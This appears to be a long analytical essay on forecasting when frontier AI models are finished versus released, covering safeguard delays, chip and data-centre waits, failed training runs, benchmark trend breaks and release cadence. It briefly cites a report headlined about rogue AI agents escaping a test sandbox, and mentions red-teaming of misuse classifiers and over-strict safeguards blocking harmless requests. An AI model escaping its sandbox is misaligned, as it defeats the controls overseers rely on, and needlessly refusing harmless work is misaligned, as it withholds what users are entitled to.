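A company that is short of chips can delay a release, or it can release the model and limit how much each customer can use. Anthropic did the latter with Fable 5, for which it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". It included the model in subscriptions only until 22 June and planned to charge extra after that, until it had more capacity.

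Competition gives companies a reason to release finished models quickly. Amodei has written that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that holds a model for three months could lose its whole lead. Anthropic released Fable 5 with stricter safeguards than it wanted, knowing they would sometimes block harmless requests, because making them more precise would have delayed the release. A company might also hold a finished model until a rival moves or an older product stops selling. None of the cases above isolates that motive, so its usual effect on the lag is unknown.

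Fear of misuse has led to longer waits. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it withheld the largest version for 264 days because it worried that people would use it to generate deceptive text. Anthropic initially kept Mythos Preview from the public because it feared that attackers would use it to break into widely used software. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a company initially withheld altogether, though this overlooks research models such as DeepMind's Chinchilla, which never became products.

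Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. It released Fable 5 63 days later. The new safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Before launch, people spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. Sixty-three days is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long misuse concerns delayed the release, although Anthropic was also finishing a new, cheaper model during that time.

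### Law

The June order interrupted access to a model that had already been released, but governments can also delay a model before its general release. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported on 1 July that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The model became publicly available on 9 July, so at least eight days of the wait came after a version was ready for outside use.

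Much more data exist on regional delays. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. Nine had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

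These figures concern access in particular regions, so they are little help in estimating how long a company kept a finished model to itself. If a model reaches Americans in March and Europeans in May, the company had finished it by March. An outsider needs to account for the European delay only when dating a model by when European customers could first use it, rather than by its first release anywhere. Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's web app in the EU 71 days later than in the US, although European developers could use it from the first day through the API, the interface for building software on the model.

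Regional delays have also become rarer. GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. The exceptions were models such as Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use.

### The holds of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several voluntary delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They apply at different points in a model's development, and only the pause on general releases directly lengthens the wait between a finished model and its release.

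Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei wrote that the company wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend. No incident prompted the decision. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The company is also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) adds that the company has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

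This six-week delay postpones the start of the next model's pretraining, not the release of a finished model, but some news coverage confused the two. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a pause in the release of Anthropic's latest model. Nolan's headline does the same, although the article under it describes the training delay correctly. A forecaster who relied on the headlines would wrongly add six weeks to the time between finishing a model and releasing it.

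Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote that the pause had delayed some launches and would last until the company improved its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause therefore has no fixed length. Anthropic had also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. The date when employees widely start using a model is therefore a weaker clue too, because it may come well after the company has a working version.

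Under the last hold, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research meant to make future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The hold need not delay a release, since testing can take place during the 14 days. The 14 days start when training ends, which is hard to define if post-training continues.

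Outsiders cannot easily check the pretraining delay either, because measuring it requires the original start date, which only Anthropic has. One LessWrong commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and might have switched its chips to post-training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably expose such a public pretence. A third pointed to the transfer of staff as a real sacrifice.

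### Why six weeks may become three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these holds. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

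The group estimates that a six-week delay to one pretraining run delays AI reaching a certain level of ability by only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can test new designs, improve the training data and do more post-training on the models they have, and the delayed run can use whatever they learn. Stopping all research for the same 42 days would delay dangerous capabilities by about 42 days, so the estimated delay is only 5–7% as long as the one a full stop would cause.

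A pretraining run that starts six weeks late may finish less than six weeks late. As an invented example, suppose the run would have taken 120 days with the chips available in November, but by January Anthropic has enough additional chips to do it in 96. It would then finish 42 + 96 − 120 = 18 days later than planned. The delay could equally well grow if Anthropic extends the run.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model because it applies again with each new system. Lifland estimates that if a company kept to it throughout the automation of AI research, that automation would be complete about two weeks later, and nearly all office work would be automated about four weeks later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and got 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days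 for a 60-day wait. Researchers lose little during each wait because they can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Critics consider the 14 days far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI was improving itself. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days if no useful work happened during them. The 37-day estimate is lower partly because work continues.

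The six-week figure is the better starting point for forecasting Anthropic's next base model, because it applies to that model's schedule. For forecasting when AI will reach a dangerous level of ability, the figure of two to three days is more suitable, but it calls for caution because it comes from a model of future research.

### How large the correction should be

How much to correct depends on which event a forecaster wants to date. The figures below are judgements based on a few cases. They apply to ordinary releases by leading companies, and a release that is known to have been held back needs a separate adjustment.

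| Event to date | Subtract from the public release date | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining, for a new base model | 3–4 months | 1–7 months |
| A version good enough for internal use or outside testing | 6 weeks | 2 weeks to 4 months |

The estimated wait between the end of pretraining and release is based on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.5, and includes post-training. It does not apply to a product that reuses an old base model, because that model's pretraining may have ended years earlier.

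Six weeks is close to the waits for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2. Most of the other testing dates are closer to release, but they show only that a version existed by then, and employees could already have been using it for weeks. The upper end of the range comes from o3's 117-day wait and the public's 105-day wait for Mythos-level ability. The final version is probably finished closer to release, perhaps only days before, since testers of recent Claude models were still receiving early versions one to two weeks before launch.

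If models improve at the usual 14 ECI points a year, a six-week lag means a company's best internal model is about 1.6 points ahead of its best public one. The values in the table range from 0.5 to 4.7 points.

The correction is of little use for a single release gap. If each lag is between two weeks and four months, the time between usable versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could be from −1.9 to 5.1 months.

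The table of past waits also leaves out models that are still waiting. Mythos Preview has not been publicly released, and any model that Anthropic has withheld since its pause began will be added only if the company releases it. An average of completed waits is therefore too short. A median works better because a model that never comes out can be counted as longer than every completed wait, without an exact figure. For Anthropic at the end of 2026, six weeks is best treated as a minimum until the company says its classifiers are good enough.

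## When chips or failed runs set the pace

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI (2025) called its largest model yet, followed 716 days later. Some of that time went into engineering, but OpenAI had also timed the project around a new cluster (a large group of linked chips), and it reportedly did at least two large training runs with disappointing results. Waiting for hardware and repeating failed runs both lengthen the gap between releases, even if a successful run is fairly short, so the gap can overstate how long the engineering took.

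### From a new chip to a working cluster

Before a company can train on a new kind of chip, the manufacturer has to launch it and make enough units, and builders have to finish a data centre with enough power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long developers wait for hardware at different levels of spending.

| What the developer needs | Spending on hardware | Usual wait |
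|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips, up to tens of thousands | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

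Construction times vary widely. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in 122 days, while Meta expects its Hyperion site to take four to five years. As a rough rule, Epoch AI adds a year of waiting for every tenfold increase in a company's total computing hardware.

Companies order hardware long before they need it and train other models in the meantime, so these waits don't add directly to release gaps. A wait delays a model only if the researchers are ready before the chips are. A company can also enlarge a training run by taking chips from other work. OpenAI decided in March 2026 to close its video app Sora, partly to free computing capacity for Spud, which became GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*.

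The launch of a new chip is a poor guide to when the next model will arrive, because developers keep using old chips for years. Epoch AI measured the time from each chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range 2.3 to 4.5. These figures are slightly too long, since companies publish models some time after training them. Developers trained an average of 9.3 frontier models on each design from the V100 onwards, so for most new models they did not have to wait for a new chip.

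### The longest sensible training run

Once the cluster works, the training run can take months. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but calculated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. If the trend continues, companies will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

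The limit exists because chips and training methods keep improving. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts early, the run has more time but uses older chips and methods. If they improve together by a factor of e^g each year, a run lasting T years achieves an amount proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year, better algorithms make training three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance. So g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. A run twice that long would achieve 26% less by the same date, and a four-month run would achieve 20% less. Because the rates of progress are uncertain, the best length could be anywhere between 6.1 and 14.2 months.

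The calculation assumes smooth progress and hardware that is fixed at the start, whereas Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through a run. Developers still have a reason to wait, because money they spend on chips today can't buy better ones next year. If methods improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best run length would fall below six months.

A single training run of sensible length therefore cannot account for the full 23 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Even if the run lasted as long as the upper end of the range, at least nine months were spent on something else.

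### A trained model can still wait for chips

Training needs one big cluster for a few months, but serving a popular model needs enough suitable chips for every customer. In late 2025 a LessWrong commenter illustrated the difference by supposing that OpenAI and xAI each finished a model with about six trillion parameters in January 2026. Nvidia's NVL72 racks have enough memory to run such a model efficiently, but few were in operation. xAI had fewer users, so it would have enough racks to offer the model to all of them. OpenAI would have to charge a high price or restrict use until mid to late 2026. Most of its customers would therefore wait at least several months longer than xAI's for a model that was equally hard to train.

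Another commenter doubted that memory was such a strict limit. DeepSeek runs its V3 model on groups of at least 320 chips spread over 40 servers, which suggests that engineers can get reasonable efficiency without the new racks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 at twice the price of GPT-5.4, somewhat before the earlier commenter expected it to have enough racks. The timing and price fit either view, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how large GPT-5.5 is.

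The first machines of a new type usually arrive several months to a year before most of the order. A company can train on the early ones and use the rest to serve customers. Nvidia's GB200 racks came out in 2024, but the largest sites using them weren't finished until 2026. The arrival of the first racks is therefore a clue to when training could begin, while the size of the whole fleet is a better clue to when a large model can go on general sale.

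Serving a large model too early is expensive. In 2025, GPT-4.5 cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering it to developers long term because of its high running costs.

### How failed runs distort the average

Epoch AI's trend in training times comes from 38 published models. Nobody outside the companies has a comparable list of the runs they abandoned. This creates selection bias, the error that arises when the outcome of an attempt affects whether outsiders see it.

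Suppose a company tries three times in a row to train a new base model. Each attempt takes four months, and only the last produces a model it can ship. If the company later discloses that model's training time, it will report four months, although the three attempts took twelve. If the first attempt began right after the previous release, outsiders see a gap of about a year between releases, and treating that gap as one training run overestimates the run's length threefold. Expecting the next model four months after work begins is the opposite mistake, since it leaves no time for failed attempts.

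The right figure depends on the question. The answers below assume that each attempt independently has a one-in-three chance of success.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How long does a run take if it is known to be going well? | 4 months from its start |
| How long does a rival need to repeat it, if it already knows a recipe that works? | About 4 months |
| How long does a company need from its first attempt to a model it can ship? | 12 months on average |
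| How much cluster time should an investor budget per shipped model? | 12 months |
| What if the company makes three attempts at once on separate clusters? | 70% chance of a model after 4 months |

The average of twelve months is four months per attempt divided by a one-in-three chance of success. Actual times vary widely, with a 33% chance of success within four months, 56% within eight and 70% within twelve. About one company in eleven would still not have succeeded after two years. The median of eight months gives the most representative single date, while the average is better for budgets.

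Stopping bad runs early would save a lot of time. If each failed run lasted one month instead of four, two failures and a success would take six months instead of twelve. But developers can't always tell early which runs are bad. In a discussion of GPT-4.5's training, OpenAI staff estimated that about half the runs that looked really bad turned out to be fine.

The press has revealed some abandoned projects. The Information reported that OpenAI began work on a model called Arrakis in late 2022, hoping to run ChatGPT more cheaply, but scrapped the launch by the middle of 2023 because the model was less efficient than expected. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Opus, then delayed it and never released it. According to BGR, it did better than the older version on tests, but not by enough to justify its size and cost. The next Opus model to be released, Claude Opus 4, arrived in May 2025, more than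 14 months after Claude 3 Opus, and an outsider looking at the two releases would have taken the gap for one long project.

Reporters hear about only some failures, so we can't calculate a failure rate from these cases. Most unsuccessful work is probably much smaller than a full training run. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that exploratory research uses more compute than training the final models.

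A model can also run into trouble after training. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, but The Information reported that most of the published gains disappeared when the company turned it into a chat product. Some of the 117 days between the demonstration and the release may therefore have gone into recovering those gains.

Companies also pause training runs that are working. In summer 2026, OpenAI paused training of a model it expected to be its biggest improvement so far after researchers noticed safety problems, according to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026). Such a pause lengthens the gap between releases without making the engineering harder.

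### Two accounts of GPT-4.5

In a recorded discussion in spring 2025, OpenAI's researchers described how they made GPT-4.5. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, they had started about two years earlier because a big new cluster was on its way, and they wanted a model ten times as smart as GPT-4.

The web page *GPT-4.5* quotes a discussion in which Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explained that no single cluster had enough chips to train the model, so OpenAI had to use several clusters and change the software it had used for GPT-4. The team first did several very large trial runs to reduce the risk. Early in training, the team's status tracker showed about two years remaining, nearly three times the longest sensible run, but the estimate fell as engineers fixed problems and the run sped up.

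Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes a fault that caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps. OpenAI's team took a long time to trace it to a basic function for adding up numbers. The researchers also thought a far smaller team could now retrain GPT-4. Much of the effort evidently came from working at a new scale for the first time and would not be needed to repeat the same run.

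In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the model, then called Orion, was behind schedule. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quotes the article as saying that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs and had run into new problems each time. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* adds the Journal's estimate that a six-month run could cost about half a billion dollars. Two former employees told Fortune that OpenAI had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5, as Jeremy Kahn reported in Andrew Nusca's newsletter *What caused OpenAI’s $19.6 billion pivot* (2025).

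Some of the runs that OpenAI's staff called trial runs may be the ones the Journal's sources called disappointing attempts, and the released model may have come from one of them. Two six-month runs would take up about half of the 23 months, but outsiders can't tell whether to count them as failures or as planned preparation.

Microsoft had expected the model around the middle of 2024. If that was also OpenAI's plan, the project took about 1.5 times as long as intended, counting from GPT-4's release. The students in Buehler and colleagues' thesis study overran by almost the same proportion.

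### Why GPT-5 used less compute

GPT-5 came out only 161 days after GPT-4.5 and probably used less training compute, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains. A forecaster who assumed that each new version number meant a larger training run would have mistakenly thought OpenAI had become several times faster.

According to Epoch AI, post-training had become a much better use of compute because new reasoning methods let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million of pretraining, with the same post-training budget. These figures cover only the final run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

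OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but a large model is slow and expensive to experiment on, and good practice tasks take time to collect. OpenAI had little time because Anthropic's models were better at programming and some people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI therefore thinks OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 would probably go back to using more compute than GPT-4.5.

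Failed pretraining may also have pushed OpenAI towards the smaller model. In November 2025 The Decoder described an internal memo by Altman and reports that OpenAI had concentrated on reasoning models because it had struggled with pretraining. During GPT-5's development, improvements that had worked on smaller models stopped working as the model grew. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024.

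The two explanations are compatible, since better post-training would make it easier to postpone fixing pretraining, but they lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI simply preferred post-training, it could have returned to large pretraining runs whenever they looked worthwhile, whereas if its pretraining methods were failing, it had to fix them first.

Kahn suggested in February 2025 that larger pretraining runs were approaching their limits. Google's success with Gemini 3 that November counts against this, because Altman credited Google with excellent work on pretraining. OpenAI's difficulties look more like a problem at one company than a limit of pretraining.

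OpenAI then fixed the problem fairly quickly. At the end of November, Chen said that the company had spent the previous six months strengthening its pretraining and that its new models could compete with Gemini 3. A model called Garlic reportedly used fixes from the earlier Shallotpeat project (Sun, 2025, *OpenAI Reportedly Develops 'Garlic' Model as CEO Declares 'Code Red' Against Google*). By January, Kourabi and Patel considered the pretraining problems solved (2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science*).

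If the renewed effort began around June 2025, it took about eleven months to lead to the release of GPT-5.5. Eleven months is a better starting point for estimating how long OpenAI's next base model will take than the 710 days from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, which include the period when pretraining was going badly. Even eleven months may be too long, because OpenAI spent part of that time on repairs it should not need to repeat.

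### Will companies stop mishandling their largest runs?

Greenblatt argues that AI companies will probably always mishandle their largest training runs to some extent, which is a reason not to expect a burst of progress once they learn to train properly. A company gets only one or a few attempts at its maximum scale, often on a cluster it has never used before. By the time its engineers have learned to train well at that scale, the company is already attempting a larger run. Rapid hiring and rushed releases cause further mistakes.

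Greenblatt also thinks that handling mistakes better would have a limited effect. He estimates that a fourfold increase in effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by the gains from better methods) is worth only about half a year of progress, and finds it hard to imagine that mistakes set progress back by more than that. If they did, a company could train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved the problems.

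Epoch AI's figures give a similar result. If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and a fourfold gain takes ln 4/ln 12 years, or 6.7 months. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, that gain would equal about 15 months of progress. Greenblatt also expects companies to find some easy improvements after scaling ends, when they can practise training at a single scale.

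His limit applies to the capability of a company's best model, and a particular base model can be delayed by much more than half a year. GPT-4.5 came out about eight months after Microsoft had expected it, but in the meantime OpenAI released o1 and demonstrated o3, both of which probably used the smaller GPT-4o base model. Past trends in overall progress already include the effects of the usual mistakes, so there is little reason to forecast much faster progress from fixing them. A forecast for a particular model has to allow for the chance that the first training run fails.

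## When past timing stops predicting the next step

A forecast from past releases assumes that the next model will be developed much as earlier ones were. People who reject such forecasts usually point to something new, such as a better training method, and conclude that the old pace no longer applies. Greenblatt made his point about mishandled training runs in a general reply to them in September 2025.

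### Advances that the trend already contains

At the time, many people expected a burst of progress because companies were acquiring better RL environments, the tasks models practice on during reinforcement learning. Greenblatt agreed that better environments would drive much of the next year's progress, but he did not expect progress to rise above the trend. He thought the trend was made up of such advances, many of which had seemed to insiders like a reason for everything to speed up, and that progress would have slowed without them.

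Suppose AI models gain 14 ECI points a year from seven advances worth two points each. An insider who hears about one of next year's advances and forecasts 14 + 2 = 16 points has counted it twice, because the 14 points already include it. A forecaster should expect a company to have promising ideas, and learning that its researchers had run out of them would be a stronger reason to change the forecast.

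Greenblatt counted perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that massively broke the trend. One was deep learning at substantial scale, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012. He was less sure about the other, the scaling up of text pretraining that began with OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018. Two in 20 years is 0.1 a year, which gives a 1 − e^(−0.1) = 9.5% chance of at least one in any given year. With only two cases, the 95% interval for that chance is wide, from about 1% to 30%.

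The number of breaks also depends on the measure. Greenblatt thought reasoning models had probably made progress somewhat faster in 2025, without a massive break. But Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning and by 14 among reasoning models. Counting that as a third break would put the yearly chance of one at 14%. One commenter noted that both of Greenblatt's cases depended on hardware, because AlexNet ran on graphics chips and large-scale pretraining needed enough money to link thousands of chips. If that pattern holds, an unusual purchase of chips may be a better warning of a break than a paper with a clever idea.

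Some people objected to Greenblatt's view because they thought companies had only just begun to take environments seriously, so past progress could not include the benefit. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort would come out of other work that was nearly as useful, and that companies have always shifted effort in this way. Others expected AI systems to reach a threshold at which they could build good environments for themselves. He thought they would first help people build mediocre ones, so the effect would grow gradually. He granted that this kind of feedback could eventually make growth faster than exponential, and that advances could also stop.

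A commenter agreed with the general argument but doubted METR's time-horizon trend in particular. Without GPT-2 and GPT-3, the trend then covered only about two years, which made it weak evidence about how it would continue. Moore's law, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, covered decades.

### How large was the jump to Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview appeared to depart from the earlier trend in Anthropic's model scores. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, which adds many internal benchmarks, so its scores differ from the public ones. For the model's system card, Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores of its leading models before a chosen break point and another to the scores of those after it. The second line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on the break point.

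A writer on LessWrong converted this into months of progress. On Anthropic's graph, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. That eight-point gain, made between 5 February and 7 April, used to take roughly six months. If the trend is split at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold; if it is split at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28-fold. Two months at the latter pace equal about 8.6 months at the old one.

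These figures don't quite agree. Eight points in 61 days is 48 points a year, three times the old pace. A slope of 67.4 points a year would have produced 11 points in that time. The writer suspected a misreading of the graph. The 4.28 figure is also uncertain, because only one model lies beyond that break point. Anthropic warned that the error bars on Mythos Preview's score were large, since few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well.

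The dates matter even more than the scores. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out. Using that date instead of the announcement date makes the pace look ten times as fast as before. However, this compares the public release of Opus 4.6 with the internal release of Mythos Preview, and staff had also used Opus 4.6 before customers did. Kwa (2026) thinks Anthropic probably had access to Opus 4.6 in the last quarter of 2025, which allows a rough comparison of internal dates.

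| Date used for Opus 4.6 | Date used for Mythos Preview | Days | Points a year | Multiple of old pace (15.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release, 5 February | Announcement, 7 April | 61 | 48 | 3.0 |
| Public release, 5 February | Internal use, 24 February | 19 | 154 | 9.8 |
| Internal use from 31 December | Internal use, 24 February | 55 | 53 | 3.4 |
| Internal use from 24 November | Internal use, 24 February | 92 | 32 | 2.0 |
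| Internal use from 1 October | Internal use, 24 February | 146 | 20 | 1.3 |

The same eight points can mean anything from slightly faster progress to a tenfold acceleration. The bottom three rows are the fairest comparison, but nobody outside Anthropic knows which is most accurate. Every row that uses 24 February probably overstates the pace, because the score presumably belongs to the finished model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found the April version much stronger at cybersecurity than the early one.

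A more stable measure is the model's distance above the old trend line. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated that it was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, compared with about three months for GPT-5.5. *How good is Mythos?* used public tests and gave much smaller estimates: level with the trend or a few weeks ahead in cybersecurity, a month or two ahead on many good benchmarks, and roughly three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test.

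Epoch AI can explain part of this disagreement. Some early comparisons used the weaker internal version, and others used tests on which both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 already scored near the maximum. Newer, harder tests showed a wide gap between the two. For general ability, the safest estimate is a lead of a few months.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to its human researchers, and withheld the details. Another likely cause is size, since Mythos Preview was the first model in a class above Opus. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had used about 10²⁷ operations to train it, roughly in line with the long-run growth in training compute. If the jump came from a single increase in size, progress would not continue at the same speed.

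### What came after it

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and it scored only one point above the old line. That score is weak evidence for some readers' conclusion that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research. Opus 4.7 belonged to the smaller class, and Anthropic must have done much of the work on it before Mythos Preview was available.

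The public ECI record then stalled for 84 days before rising quickly. Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June with 162.5. By 27 August, Epoch AI's trend line had reached 165.0, so the best public model was about two months behind it. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 166 on 1 September, and GPT-6 Astra, released two days later, scored 169. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month.

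Progress since GPT-5's release was 11.7 points a year when measured on 31 August, 17.7 on 3 September and 19 on 9 November. Greenblatt's case for continuity looked excellent until the end of August and rather doubtful ten weeks later.

Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the trend line, a level the trend predicted five months later. The upper end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for a new leader on that date was almost exactly 174, so by that test the model was barely consistent with the old trend. Mythos Preview had been similarly far above Anthropic's own trend line. Two such models in seven months are harder to dismiss as chance than one, although the slow summer between them makes chance more plausible.

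The LessWrong writer also projected what would happen if the jump marked a lasting change. If Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon was 87 hours and doubled every month, models would complete tasks that take a person 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. The writer thought this was unlikely and that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

Time horizons are a poor way to check the hypothetical, because METR could establish only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours and has since changed its tasks. The ECI allows a rough test. If horizons doubled every three months while ECI scores rose 15.7 points a year, one doubling corresponds to 3.9 points. Monthly doublings from 7 April to 9 November would have added about 28 points.

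Mythos Preview has no score in Epoch AI's list, so this estimate uses Fable 5, which is about as capable, instead. Fable 5.2 scores 11.5 points higher than Fable 5. The usual rate of 14 points a year would have added about eight points over those seven months. Progress after Mythos Preview was therefore faster than the old trend but less than half as fast as the hypothetical, at roughly one doubling every two and a half months.

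### Are models appearing more often?

On 19 June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, suggested that if AI can improve itself even in a limited way, we should see companies ship models and products more often. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Plotting AI model release cadence* checked the claim by counting major model releases since early 2023, and found that those two companies were speeding up while Google, Meta and DeepSeek were not.

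Industry-wide counts show a much larger change. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a report that software compiled from public web pages, lists 21 releases by ten companies in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. The average gap between releases fell from 17.4 days in 2023 to 4.3 days in 2025.

A pooled gap like this shrinks whenever another company joins in. If companies release models at average intervals of g₁, g₂ and so on, then

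pooled gap = 1/(1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + …)

Ten companies that each release a model every 100 days together release one every ten days on average. With ten more such companies, the average gap falls to five days, even though no company works faster.

Counting variants also makes releases look more frequent. Epoch AI's list has 11 OpenAI entries over the 154 days from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, including Pro, Mini, Nano and Instant versions, or one every 15 days. Counting only the four version numbers gives one every 51 days. The choice also affects which company appears to release more models. Keenable's list has 63 models from OpenAI and 27 from Anthropic since 2018, while the count of major models since 2023 has 11 from OpenAI and 13 from Anthropic.

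One remedy is to count only the releases in which a company beat its own best ECI score. This leaves out small versions and minor updates. The table applies that rule to Epoch AI's list, with the average number of days per new best in brackets.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 1 January to 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 (73 days) | 5 (73 days) | 3 (75 days) |
| Anthropic | 3 (122 days) | 5 (73 days) | 4 (56 days) |
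| Google | 3 (122 days) | 4 (91 days) | 2 (113 days) |
| DeepSeek | 2 (183 days) | 4 (91 days) | 3 (75 days) |

By this measure, Anthropic's pace roughly doubled and OpenAI's did not change, which supports only half of Mollick's claim. DeepSeek sped up too, though two of its three new bests in 2026 came within two weeks of each other. Each company has so few releases that adding or removing one model can change these results.

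The gap between successive industry leaders also fell. In Epoch AI's data, a new top score came every 110 days on average from GPT-4 to o1-mini, every 65 days from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and every 41 days from GPT-5 Pro to Fable 5. The next top score took 84 days. Keenable used another index and found that the last five gaps averaged 147 days at the end of 2024, 16 at the end of 2025 and 28 in July 2026.

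Having more competitors also shortens the time between new records. When three companies are almost level, each can take the lead with a small improvement, so the record changes hands often even if every company keeps its old pace. Points gained per year are a safer measure because they don't depend on how many releases produced the gain. The top score rose about 13 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5 Pro, and about 18 points a year between GPT-5 Pro and Fable 5. The rate of progress therefore rose by about 40%, much less than the pooled counts suggest.

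By Little's law, even a faster pace of releases would not show that lead times are shrinking. An outsider needs evidence about the work itself to tell whether they are.

### AI as the engineer

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In October, Infobae reported on a securities filing in which Anthropic said that Claude made over 90% of code contributions in September and that the amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 amount.

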